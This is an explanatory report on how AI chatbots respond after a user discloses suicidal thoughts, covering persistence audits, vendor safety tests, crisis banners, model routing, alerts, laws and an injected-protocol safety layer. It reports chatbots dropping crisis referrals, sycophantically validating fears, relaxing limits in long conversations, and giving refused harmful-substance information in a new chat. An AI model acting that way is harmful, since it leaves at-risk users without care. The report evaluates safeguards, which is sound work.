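| Passive wish to be dead | 3.01 | 40.0% |
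| Active suicidal thoughts | 3.30 | 52.6% |
| Intent to act | 4.27 | 68.4% |

Chatbots gave 1.26 more refusals when users stated intent than when they expressed a passive wish. The most persistent chatbot gave almost ten more refusals than the least persistent. The number of repeated referrals a user in crisis receives therefore depends much more on which chatbot they use than on what they say.

Severity had a stronger effect after the subject change. After adjusting for differences between chatbots, the researchers estimated that the odds of a renewed referral were about ten times higher following a disclosure of intent than following a passive wish. The raw percentages in the table give a ratio of about three. The adjusted estimate is higher because it compares each chatbot with itself, while the raw percentages mix in chatbots that almost always or almost never renew the referral, whatever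 the user said.

This pattern is reasonable for a system with no exit rule. The models seem to treat a stated intention to act as still relevant several messages later, when the user is asking how people told the time before clocks. But in nearly a third of the conversations that opened with such an intention, the models made no further referral after the user changed the subject.

### Newer versions persist less

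The audit included five pairs of consecutive versions of the same chatbot, and in every pair the newer version sustained fewer refusals. Persistence fell by about half in the two OpenAI pairs. It fell from 9.94 to 9.33 in Gemini Flash, and in the two Claude pairs it was already so close to zero that it had little room to fall.

The newer versions' other behaviour changed in different directions, so it would be premature to conclude that they are less careful. Claude Opus 5.5 repeated the referral after the subject change in 76.0% of conversations, up from 58.7% for Claude Opus 5. Both newer Claude models were more likely than their predecessors to tell the user to put dangerous things out of reach, while both newer OpenAI models were less likely to. GPT-6 Luna asked about safety in 53.9% of its replies about medieval history, down from 90.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna, a drop some users would consider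 an improvement.

Nepal and colleagues say that their data cannot explain the decline in persistence. The companies may have been responding to complaints about repetitive safety messages. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, most people who had received generic or repetitive replies said a chatbot should not answer that way. Training a model to avoid such replies could easily make it stop mentioning helplines after a user declines them once.

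Whatever the cause, the unwritten exit rule can change with each new model, and companies release new models often. OpenRouter, the service the researchers used for the audit, listed Gemini 3.8 Flash 20 days after Gemini 3.7 Flash. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced another model in November, after the audit. The researchers recommend testing every release separately, which seems like the minimum for an unwritten safeguard.

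### Asking why the user said no

The chatbots rarely asked why the user was refusing help. Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help, only 173 (2.0%) asked what was getting in the way.

The reasons can be specific. One participant in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues feared a hospital admission because a sick husband depended on them. Another user may have had a bad experience with a crisis line. Repeating the crisis line's number addresses neither concern.

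The 2.0% figure slightly understates the chatbots' efforts. The human rater noticed that some replies guessed at an obstacle and addressed it, for example by saying that a service was free and confidential, and the researchers did not count these guesses as questions. The most persistent chatbots also wrote a large share of the urging replies, so the figure reflects their habits more than those of the other chatbots. GLM 5.3 asked about obstacles in 12.2% of its replies to refusals and Kimi K3 in 9.0%, though both usually gave up on the referral early.

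Nepal and colleagues suggest borrowing from gatekeeper training, which teaches people without clinical qualifications to respond to someone who is suicidal. In one programme, Question, Persuade, Refer, trainees learn to raise the subject of suicide openly, persuade the person to get help and refer them to it. Persuading includes finding out what stops the person from accepting help and trying to solve it. A chatbot could do the same with a single question, such as "What makes calling feel impossible tonight?"

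It is uncertain whether this would get more people to seek help. The researchers note that programmes to encourage help-seeking have improved people's attitudes but, on average, not their behaviour. People with more severe symptoms also tend to be the least willing to seek help, so a chatbot is likely to meet refusals from the users who most need persuading.

The researchers therefore did not mark the replies as right or wrong. They consider the right degree of persistence an open question, and answering it requires experiments that measure whether people get help, as well as the views of those affected. Until someone runs such experiments, there is no basis for calling a persistence score of 9.94 better than 0.01. The more defensible criticism is that no chatbot combined persistence, attention to safety, honesty about its limits and interest in the user's reasons for refusing, although nothing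 obvious prevents a model from doing all four.

### Anthropic's tests of longer conversations

Companies also run their own tests, and these do mark replies as appropriate or inappropriate. In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude without its system prompt on single messages and longer conversations about suicide and self-harm. On single messages involving clear risk, its newest models responded appropriately about 99% of the time. In the longer conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 78% and the older Claude Opus 4.1 in 56%. The criteria included whether Claude asked clarifying questions and offered resources "without being overbearing".

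That criterion may help to explain the Claude results in the audit. If graders penalise a model for pressing a referral on someone who has declined it, training to their standard will tend to make the model drop the referral. Nepal and colleagues find it hard to justify dropping a referral after one refusal, so the same reply may pass one test and fail the other.

Newer figures are lower. In September 2026, Anthropic published a system card, the document a developer releases with a new model to describe its tests, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Another model played the users, following descriptions by Anthropic's policy experts, and a conversation passed only if Claude behaved appropriately throughout. The results for suicide and self-harm were:

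| Model | No system prompt | With the system prompt on Claude's website |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58% (± 14) | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |

Anthropic regularly revises these tests and notes that a model's results can differ from one system card to the next, so the fall from 86% to around 60% does not show that Claude's behaviour got worse. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, quotes 82% for a release between the two sets and adds that even these test conversations tend to be relatively short.

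The two columns in the table are a fairer comparison because they come from the same card. Adding the system prompt raised the pass rate by 21 to 42 percentage points. The prompt is only text, so these models can evidently behave much better in such conversations than they do by default. In June, when Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 handled some discussions of suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, Anthropic also dealt with most of the problem by updating the prompt.

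These results also limit what we can conclude from the audit about Claude's website. Nepal and colleagues tested the models without a system prompt, so their figures apply to apps that developers build on the bare model. People using the website might see quite different responses.

Anthropic's reviewers reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 sometimes validated users' fears about seeking help and mildly amplified their bad experiences with crisis services. Anthropic judged this undesirable even though the replies still directed users towards human support. The weakness matters particularly after a refusal. A user who says the crisis line was useless last time deserves sympathy, but agreeing too warmly gives them another reason not to call.

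Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's mental health results as comparable to those of Claude Opus 5. The two models were also similar in the audit, where both usually dropped the referral the first time the user refused it.

### Recovering from a conversation that has gone wrong

A model may also have to correct its own earlier mistakes. In its 2025 tests, Anthropic had newer models continue, from the middle, real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that users had shared through a feedback button. The earlier replies came from older Claude models, which had sometimes handled the situation badly. The new model treats those replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which makes it harder to change direction.

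Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of these cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73% and Claude Opus 4.1 in 36%. The large improvement from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 suggests that training can teach a model to depart from what it has already written. Opus 4.5 also scored higher here than on the ordinary multi-turn test, but the two tests used different conversations, so the difference may mean little.

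This pull towards consistency may also make a premature return to ordinary conversation reinforce itself. Once a chatbot has written ten cheerful replies about castles, those replies are part of the text that shapes the eleventh, so each ordinary answer may make another more likely. Anthropic did not test this case directly, because its conversations had drifted towards concerning subjects rather than harmless ones.

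The models did much worse in a related test, in which Anthropic had them continue older conversations where Claude may have been sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic had not selected these conversations for bad replies, so many may have needed no correction. But it attributes the pattern partly to a trade-off, since it had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more and testers sometimes found this excessive. A chatbot is in much the same position when a user says they are fine and wants to hear that it believes them.

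### Whether safeguards weaken as conversations grow

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It gave no figures for how often this happens or after how many messages. The company said it was strengthening the safeguards for long conversations and published newer results in May 2026.

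Long conversations can go wrong more often than short ones even if the model's replies don't get worse along the way. Suppose each reply independently has a 95% chance of being appropriate. Then only about 60% of ten-reply conversations will be appropriate throughout, which matches Claude Fable 5.1's score without a system prompt. The company should fix the problem whether the risk is constant or grows during the conversation, but the remedies differ. If every reply carries the same small risk, the model needs to be more reliable in general, whereas a reminder of the disclosure might be enough if later replies are worse.

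The accumulated chance of failure over several replies may not fully explain the Claude figures. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 99.3% of single messages posing a potential risk. At that rate, ten independent replies would all pass about 93% of the time, well above 60%. But passing the longer test also requires more than harmlessness, so part of the gap comes from stricter marking. The same system card has more direct but less precise evidence. In several policy areas, reviewers saw Claude Mythos 5.1 sometimes relax a limit it had already set in a long conversation. They said the pattern was not pervasive, and their review covered harmful requests in general, while a separate part of the card covered mental health.

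*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) measured how replies from OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model from the Allen Institute for AI, changed from turn to turn. In each conversation, one of 43 American mental health professionals and trainees played a fictional client who disclosed seven risk factors one after another, such as hopelessness, a past suicide attempt or a stay in a psychiatric hospital. The participants put each disclosure into their own words and recorded whether the reply named the risk, expressed empathy, encouraged the client to seek support, gave a specific resource and invited the client to keep talking about the problem.

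The model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support. It invited the client to continue in only 14% of its 829 replies, and did so less often as the conversation went on. When a client disclosed self-injury without suicidal intent, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% on the first turn to 0.8% on the seventh. The odds that the model would acknowledge the risk rose by 62% for roughly every two turns.

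The model named the danger more and more often while doing less to keep the person talking. Judd and colleagues argue that someone who has turned to a chatbot to say what they cannot say elsewhere may feel stigmatized or abandoned by this response, and may be less willing to seek help afterwards. They did not measure the effect on real users.

The study does not isolate the effect of length, because each turn also added a risk factor. The model may have withdrawn because the conversation was longer, because the client seemed to be in more danger, or both. The researchers tested five of the 5,040 possible orders of the seven factors, and only one participant coded each reply.

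The withdrawal may also be peculiar to OLMo-2-32b or to models of its time. In the 2026 audit, 14 of the 17 chatbots offered to continue the conversation in at least 82.5% of their replies to refusals. The other three, the two Gemini Flash models and Grok 4.7, rarely did. The two studies used different definitions, since the audit counted an offer to keep talking about anything, but that probably doesn't explain such a wide gap. Most recent chatbots seem more likely to try to keep the user talking than to withdraw.

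Nepal and colleagues cite work from 2026 that found models take on more responsibility and more professional roles as long mental health conversations continue. They also cite research that found chatbots can amplify users' psychological vulnerabilities over a conversation, although newer models did so less often.

A cleaner test of weakening would keep the disclosure and the last message the same and vary only the amount of harmless conversation between them. Neither the audit nor the OLMo study did this. The request about the dog would work well as the last message. It could come immediately after the disclosure in some conversations and after five, fifty or two hundred messages about castles in others. If the model replies with a question about what has changed when the request comes immediately, but writes a cheerful advertisement when it comes after two hundred messages, the length of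 the conversation caused the difference.

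## Separate classifiers, crisis notices and model switching

In addition to training the chat model, a company can run a second system that checks the conversation for signs of risk. When it finds them, the system may show a notice, have a different model write the next reply, pause the chat or alert someone the user knows. Most of these measures apply only at the moment the system detects risk. If the user then moves on to medieval history, how careful the next reply is still usually depends on the chat model's training.

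### What a separate classifier adds

A classifier takes some text as its input, which may be the newest message, the last few messages or the whole conversation. It returns a score for how likely it is that the user is at risk, and the software acts if the score passes a threshold. (The software can also respond by adding instructions to the chat model's input, which is a different design because it changes what the model reads.)

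The company chooses the threshold, which should depend on how much harm a false alarm would do. A user can close an unnecessary banner in a second. An unnecessary switch to another model changes the reply, and nobody can take back an unnecessary message to the user's mother. So the company might reasonably use the same classifier to show a banner at a low score and contact a relative only at a very high one.

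With a separate classifier, the company can retrain it or move the threshold without changing the chat model. It can also keep the classifier when it releases a new chat model, which is useful because the newer models in the audit by Nepal and colleagues dropped the referral sooner.

A separate classifier should also be less prone to drift with the tone of the conversation. Having written several cheerful answers about castles may make the chat model more likely to write another. The classifier did not write those answers, and if it scores only the newest message, it does not receive them as input.

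None of this helps if the classifier doesn't trigger. *What AI chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026) cites a test in which a consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 written cases involving suicidal thoughts. The article appears on the website of a company that has its own app, and the sample is small, but ten misses are hard to attribute to chance.

### The Claude banner

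On Claude's website, the classifier scans active conversations and triggers the banner when a user may be expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm. According to Anthropic's published protocol, the banner can also appear when a user wants advice on helping someone else or when a conversation involves fiction centred on these themes.

Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that the crisis banner comes from a separate detection system, not Claude. ThroughLine, which maintains a worldwide directory of verified helplines, supplies the banner's contacts based on the user's location. Ignoring the banner doesn't affect the user's account. Anthropic would rather offer support that nobody needs than miss someone who could use it, which is reasonable because users can easily dismiss the banner.

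After the banner has appeared, it does not appear again for about two hours. This explicit timer limits how often the notice can return and does not affect how Claude speaks. Two hours is close to the average length of a spell of strong suicidal thinking in the study by Coppersmith and colleagues, so the banner becomes available again around when the first spell may have passed.

The timer prevents a stream of identical notices, but a user can get much worse in two hours. Suppose the user in the example discloses suicidal thoughts at ten in the evening and asks about the dog at eleven. Even if the classifier flags the request as a warning sign, no new banner will appear, so the user can see a response to that sign only in Claude's reply. The banner from an hour earlier won't stop Claude from writing a cheerful advertisement for the dog.

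The banner can also offer a safety plan, which the user makes in about five minutes with a free tool from the nonprofit Koko. Anthropic advises people to make the plan when they feel a little steadier, but the classifier triggers the offer when it detects distress, so the user is likely to see it at a bad time for making one. A calm stretch of conversation, such as one about castles, would be a better time, but Claude would then have to bring up the plan itself.

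Anthropic's protocol gives only general guidance for what comes after the notice. Claude should remain supportive and encourage the user to connect with other people. It has no separate step for a user who declines and no condition for returning to ordinary conversation.

### Notices in other products

According to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, the "Help is available" and "Just checking in" messages can appear in response to what the user types or to pages the user views in Atlas, OpenAI's browser. Someone who reads a news report about a suicide in Atlas might therefore see one without typing anything.

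Gemini's notice lasts longer, staying visible for the rest of the conversation once a potential crisis has activated it. *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes this design, which lets a user call, text or chat with a crisis line, or visit its website, with one touch. According to Engadget's *Google updates Gemini's mental health safeguards*, the panel also has a button to dismiss it.

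A notice that stays in view has an advantage over one that returns every few messages, because the user can ignore it during the history lesson and still find it when the dog comes up. The chatbot also does not need to mention the helpline in every reply. But people stop noticing things that are always on the screen, and a notice cannot replace the chatbot asking why the dog needs a new home.

When Harrison Dupré tested Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, a pop-up notice appeared once and never came back as the chat went on (*After Teen's Suicide, Character.AI Is Still Hosting Dozens of Suicide-Themed Chatbots*). The test is an older one, and the company may have changed this since.

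Replika, a companion app, leaves more for the user to do. Its help page tells people in crisis to exit the app and call emergency services. An older post on its blog describes a "Get Help" button above the text field that opens a list of situations. Choosing "I am in crisis" brings up a warning and a hotline number. Users quoted in IBTimes UK's *Mental Health and AI* reported that the app stopped the conversation and gave a hotline when they talked about suicide, though these accounts are scattered and fairly old.

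Other companion apps intervene in the chat itself. CHAI's *Safety Center* states that the app scans every user message for self-harm content and, when it detects some, either refuses to reply or substitutes a safer reply. It also shows a crisis notice when a user expresses intent to self-harm. Under Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025), the chatbot Pi refers users to local helplines and may also pause the conversation so that the user takes a break. The protocol does not specify how long the pause lasts or how Pi resumes.

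Pausing or refusing ensures that no cheerful reply follows a disclosure, but it also takes the conversation away from someone who may have nobody else to talk to. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, argue that ending a conversation and displaying a crisis number may not be adequate support by clinical standards, and that cutting off a user in crisis may itself harm them. In the example, the user would never reach the topic of castles. They might ask about the dog in another app, which would have no record of the disclosure.

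The same primer cites research in which a "warm handoff", where a provider connects the person directly to the next service, worked significantly better than an electronic referral for adolescents with depression and anxiety. Gemini's one-touch call is a small step toward this, but the user still has to make the call and explain everything again to a stranger.

### How ChatGPT switches models

When a chatbot switches models, a different model writes the reply, whereas a crisis notice leaves the reply unchanged. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had selected. Reasoning models spend longer working through the context before they answer, and OpenAI's tests had found that they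 follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

By the end of the month the company was testing the system. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced on Simon Willison's blog (2025) that routing "happens on a per-message basis" and that the switch away from the default model is temporary. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

The user saw only a reply, with no notice that the model had changed. The Decoder noted that Turley's statement extended the trigger from acute distress to any sensitive or emotional topic. The Decoder also described one user's technical analysis, in which the system often sent harmless emotional messages and questions about the chatbot's own persona to a stricter model. One user's analysis cannot establish how often this happened, but a broad trigger fits Turley's description. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to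 furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that users could not turn the switching off.

It is unclear whether ChatGPT still works this way. OpenAI does not seem to have announced an end to per-message routing, and the audit by Nepal and colleagues did not cover the ChatGPT website. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated the default model to recognise distress and respond to it better, which reduces the harm when the router misses something and the default model answers. By 2026, OpenAI was describing how ChatGPT uses earlier signs of distress to decide when to be more cautious, which suggests that the company had come to think single messages gave too little information.

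### The castles and the dog under per-message routing

"Per message" describes how often the software chooses a model, but not how much text it considers each time. OpenAI's first announcement mentioned "conversation context". The amount of text considered greatly changes the outcome of the example. The table shows the likely result for two hypothetical routers, with "safety model" meaning the more careful model.

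| The user's message | Router that reads only the newest message | Router that reads the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Discloses suicidal thoughts | Safety model | Safety model |
| Declines the helpline | Probably the default model | Safety model |
| Asks about medieval history | Default model | Depends on how the router weighs an old disclosure |
| Asks for help rehoming the dog | Default model | Probably the safety model |

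With the first router, protective mode may end before the conversation reaches the castles. Suppose the safety model gives the helpline number and the user replies, "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." That reply doesn't mention suicide, so the router could switch to the default model just as the user declines the helpline.

The default model still has the disclosure in its input when the user asks about the dog, but only its training determines whether the reply reflects it. The router helps little here, because a threshold low enough to catch that request on its own would also send many people to the safety model who are asking only because they have a new landlord.

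The second router can combine the request with the disclosure, and the two together are a much stronger sign of risk. But the disclosure is still in the text when the user asks what medieval people ate, so a router that reacts to it will keep the safety model in place for the whole history lesson. If the router gives the disclosure less weight as it ages, somebody has to decide how quickly. One option is to limit the input to the last ten messages, but then the disclosure stops counting after ten messages whether or not the user is any safer.

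Frequent switching also disrupts conversations for people who were never at risk. If a router wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, each independently, about a third of 40-message conversations would include at least one needless switch. Real errors cluster, so fewer conversations would be affected, but those would tend to be emotional ones with several errors each. Because the models are trained differently, a chatbot that was joking may turn formal for one reply and then start joking again. Nothing on the screen explains the change, so the user has to guess the reason.

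### Alerts to trusted contacts and parents

Crisis notices and model switching work only while the user is in the chat, whereas an alert to another person can lead to contact with the user after the chat ends.

In May 2026, OpenAI began offering adults a feature called Trusted Contact. The user nominates one other adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring finds that the user may be discussing suicide in a way that indicates a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then assesses the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message asking them to check in with the user.

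The message gives only the general reason and includes nothing from the chat. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* adds that no reviewer will see the conversation and no alert will go out unless the user has received a warning. Warning the user first is fair, but someone who dreads the alert may respond by insisting that they are fine. That denial would be especially weak evidence that the danger has passed.

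Both of OpenAI's descriptions end with the notification and mention no change in how ChatGPT speaks afterwards, so the user could presumably be talking about castles again when a friend calls. It would help if the model had a record of the alert, because it could then ask whether the friend had been in touch, which would be more natural than offering the helpline a third time.

An hour is fast for human review, but most of the patients in the Innsbruck study acted within minutes of deciding to. If the user mentions suicide only after deciding to act, the alert may well come too late. It is more likely to help if the user mentions suicide earlier, and a friend's visit the next day still falls within the long period of raised risk.

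The feature also has to be set up first, and *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* (Chatterjee, September 2026) reported that this may be difficult for someone in crisis. Review may also be a bottleneck. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read, though this may not be the group that handles trusted contacts.

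Parents can receive similar alerts if they link their account to their child's. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports tests of these alerts run before and after OpenAI launched a mode for teenagers in August 2026. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates technology for families, and its funders include makers of some of the products it evaluates.

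In one test, the institute's staff posed as four teenagers with problems such as suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an eating disorder. They used more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent, and held conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. Every conversation contained explicit disclosures, but none led to an alert.

Longer tests produced four alerts. On one account, testers sent 990 messages over several weeks, 541 of which psychiatrists had judged in advance to warrant a crisis resource. These messages led to two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure and the other three days after it. On a second account, used after the launch, 450 messages led to two alerts, each within an hour of testing on the topic. Neither of these alerts gave the time of the conversation, and ChatGPT did not repeat either one as the testers kept writing about suicide,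 self-harm and eating disorders.

The institute concludes that alerts depend more on a history of worrying conversations than on the severity of any one message. OpenAI's explanation was that alerts can work only after accounts have been linked for about three hours. Some of the accounts that produced no alerts had been linked for longer, so the delay does not explain every failure. Still, four alerts from two accounts are too few to show what triggers them.

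The lack of repeat alerts matters most when a child relapses. A parent who receives one alert, talks to the child and finds them calmer may take later silence as good news, although in the test it did not mean the child was doing better. An alert for every new message would soon become unbearable, but parents could tolerate a second one after a quiet day, particularly if it made clear that the concern had returned.

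### Common Sense Media's test of Claude

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) tested Claude as consumers use it, on the website and in the mobile app, whereas most tests examine one part of a system. The testing ran between January and 25 February 2026 and covered Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. The testers used accounts meant to represent users aged 13 to 17, although Anthropic restricts Claude to adults.

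The testers found that when a user signalled a crisis or self-harm, Claude showed crisis resources and held firm even if the user pushed back or tried to change the subject. Claude also tended to take earlier signs of distress into account when a later question might have seemed innocuous on its own. The request about the dog is such a question, so this is encouraging, though the testers did not measure how many messages could come between the signs of distress and the later question.

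In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, by contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always dropped the referral at the first refusal. But the audit used newer models without a system prompt, while Common Sense Media's result reflects the model, the system prompt and the product's other safeguards together. The apparent age of the users probably mattered too. Claude repeatedly asked the testers how old they were and, when they avoided the question, treated them as teenagers. The banner does not write the replies, so it cannot explain why they stayed firm, but it is unclear from the test which of the other layers was responsible.

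In one case from the test, a tester described symptoms of serious psychosis and refused to get help. Claude named the situation directly and made clear that it would not continue the conversation. Common Sense Media counts this as a strength, and elsewhere criticises Claude for asking follow-up questions in sensitive conversations when it should quickly hand over to real-world care. Saltz and Leibowicz would worry that ending the conversation abandons the user. Their worry seems stronger when the user has already turned down the helpline, since refusing to talk does not make them any more likely to call.

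Claude often stopped being cautious when the testers opened a new chat. After disclosing suicidal thoughts in one conversation, they could start another and immediately get detailed information about harmful substances that Claude had just refused to give. Common Sense Media's *Claude*, the web version of the assessment, notes that this happened even with the memory features on.

### What the law requires after a disclosure

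California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, centers on crisis notices. Under the text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), operators may let a companion chatbot engage with users only if they maintain a protocol for preventing it from producing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include a notification that refers the user to crisis services. Operators must also publish details of the protocol, which is why Inflection AI's document exists. From July 2027, they must report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243*.

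The duty to prevent harmful content applies throughout a conversation, but an operator meets the duty to refer by showing the notice. The law sets no period of caution afterwards, no procedure for a user who declines the referral and no test for relapse. A chatbot could therefore comply with the referral duty even if it resumed joking with the user immediately after displaying a helpline.

The annual reports will include the number of crisis referrals an operator has issued. This figure should show whether the notices appear at all, but not how many users saw them or what the chatbot did next.

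An industry group has objected that California's law defines "companion chatbot" too broadly, according to a State Assembly committee's analysis of a later bill. The group would prefer New York's definition.

New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to refer the user to crisis services when they detect one. It also requires a reminder, at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, that the user is not talking to a human. The timing of the reminder doesn't depend on risk, so New York requires little more than California does in the hours after a disclosure.

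In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed a much stronger measure for AI services that imitate human personalities. If a user explicitly stated an intention to commit suicide or self-harm, a human would have to take over the conversation, and the provider would have to contact a guardian or emergency contact. The final rules may differ from this draft. The proposal went well beyond American practice at the time. In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that passed users at risk of suicide directly to human support.

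A human who takes over can ask about the dog and judge the answer, which a banner can't do. But unless the human stays permanently, someone has to decide when to return the conversation to the chatbot and what to tell it about the part it missed.

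## Safety instructions injected into the conversation

Protocol injection adds safety instructions to the text a model reads before it writes the next reply. Unlike a crisis banner or a model switch, it changes what the model reads while keeping the same model. Sword Health, a digital health company, gives the most detailed account of such a system. In its tests, the added instructions greatly improved how two general-purpose models answered people at risk. The tests did not cover when to remove the instructions, which matters because in a long conversation an instruction can lose its effect while the person is still in danger, or continue to affect replies after the danger has passed.

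### Three steps before the reply

*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes a software layer that runs outside the chat model, so a developer can use it with different models without retraining them. First, a classifier with 4 billion parameters, small by current standards, reads each user message together with the whole conversation before it. It labels the message as safe, a sign of self-harm or a sign of harm to others. The developers tuned the classifier to miss as few signs of risk as possible, accepting more false alarms.

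Before acting on that label, the layer passes flagged messages to a "pass-gate", a larger model (GPT-5-chat) instructed to reason about whether the danger is current. The pass-gate should dismiss flags on metaphors, exaggeration, academic questions and memories of a past crisis with no sign of present risk. On one public collection of single messages, it cut the share of harmless messages that the layer flagged from 10% to 1.6%, while sensitivity fell by about one percentage point. On a collection of Reddit posts about mental health, that share fell less, from 7.5% to 5.9%.

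If the pass-gate confirms the risk, the software adds a protocol to the chat model's input. For self-harm, the model should acknowledge the disclosure with empathy, state its concern openly and point to crisis services if the danger is imminent. It should then continue the conversation. When a signal is ambiguous, it should ask for clarification before escalating.

In the example conversation, the disclosure would trigger the protocol at once. The design also suits the request about the dog, because the classifier reads it together with the disclosure, and the prescribed response to an ambiguous sign is to ask a question. But after an hour of talk about castles, the pass-gate might classify the disclosure as a memory with no present risk, and the model would then get no instruction.

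For the messages in between, the layer uses what Areias and colleagues call short-term conversational state tracking, which keeps the guidance active from one turn to the next while the risk continues, without starting it again. Without this, every worrying message could restart the protocol, and the user might get the helpline number each time. A message that the classifier missed would get an unguided reply. State tracking therefore gives the system a protective mode that the software controls, instead of one that depends on the model's training. But the researchers describe it in a single sentence and don't say how long the mode lasts or what ends it.

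### Two hundred invented patients

To test the layer, the researchers built 200 fictional patients from real people's accounts of their mental health. A language model played each patient in conversations with GPT-5-chat and with Qwen3.5-27B, an open-source model. Removing duplicates and two failed runs left 662 transcripts, with 9,348 turns in total. Half of the conversations had 13 turns or fewer.

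Each pair of conversations was identical until the pass-gate first confirmed a risk. After that, the model received the protocol in one version and continued with no intervention from the layer in the other. This is a good design because nothing the patient said earlier can explain a difference between the two versions.

Five licensed American psychologists rated the transcripts without knowing that there were two versions. At least three read each transcript. They marked the messages that showed risk, then judged how well the model had responded over the whole conversation. The table shows the researchers' estimates of how often each judgement applied.

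| Psychologists' judgement | GPT-5-chat alone | GPT-5-chat with the layer | Qwen3.5-27B alone | Qwen3.5-27B with the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper escalation | 62.9% | 88.5% | 28.3% | 87.5% |
| Under-escalation | 31.5% | 6.2% | 63.9% | 4.3% |
| No meaningful safety response | 1.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Over-escalation | 3.9% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 8.1% |

The layer brought two very different models to almost the same level, so a shared protocol might reduce the large differences between chatbots that Nepal and colleagues found. The size of the improvement is uncertain, with plausible ranges of 7 to 50 percentage points for GPT-5-chat and 39 to 74 for Qwen3.5-27B. The psychologists also agreed only moderately about what counted as proper escalation. The increases in over-escalation are small enough that they could be due to chance.

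Unusually for this field, the scoring rules cover the return to ordinary conversation. Returning too soon counted as under-escalation, and proper escalation required staying with the safety issue "until it is addressed". A separate rapport rating depended partly on whether the model returned to therapeutic dialogue when clinically appropriate. However, under-escalation also included faults such as missing resources and weak follow-up, and Areias and colleagues do not break the figure down, so the large drop could come entirely from models that now mentioned a crisis line. The "ordinary" conversation in these tests was also about the patient's problems, which are much closer to the crisis than a topic such as medieval history.

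Psychologists gave Qwen3.5-27B one of the top two rapport ratings in an estimated 70% of cases with the layer and 55% without it. For GPT-5-chat, adding the layer lowered the share from about 76% to 70%, a difference that could be chance. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the protocol preserves the model's warmth, because the lowest rating applied to a model that missed or mishandled the risk. A friendly reply that overlooked a disclosure would therefore score badly, and Qwen3.5-27B may have gained mainly because it stopped overlooking disclosures. The psychologists also agreed less on rapport than on escalation.

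The experiment does not show whether the timing of the instructions matters, because the researchers only compared conversations with and without the layer. They did not try the same protocol as a standing part of the system prompt. They argue that prompting alone is insufficient, and cite an earlier study in which more than a third of replies were inappropriate even with a system prompt that encouraged good responses. In Anthropic's own tests, however, Claude did much better with the website's system prompt than without it. A third version of each conversation, with the protocol present from the first message, would have helped to settle whether timing matters.

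### Detection by conversation and by turn

Over a whole conversation, the layer had a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.85. For individual turns, the sensitivity was only 0.57 and the specificity 0.96.

The conversation-level test is easier to pass because the layer only has to flag the risk somewhere in the conversation. At turn level, its label for each message has to match the psychologists' labels, and the psychologists did not always agree. When more than one of them saw risk in a conversation, they agreed on the turn where it began in 61% of cases. One psychologist's mark was enough to label a turn as risky, so the layer had to match whichever psychologist was most cautious.

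Areias and colleagues attribute much of the gap to this kind of disagreement over timing. In the 264 conversations with risk, the layer's first flag came on the same turn as the psychologists' in 55% of cases, one turn later in 14% and at least two turns later in 21%. It came early in 2% and never came in 8%. With a late flag, the user still gets one or more unguided replies after saying something worrying. A missed turn should matter less once the protocol is active, because state tracking keeps the guidance in place. But after the protocol has lapsed, the layer has to detect the new danger from scratch.

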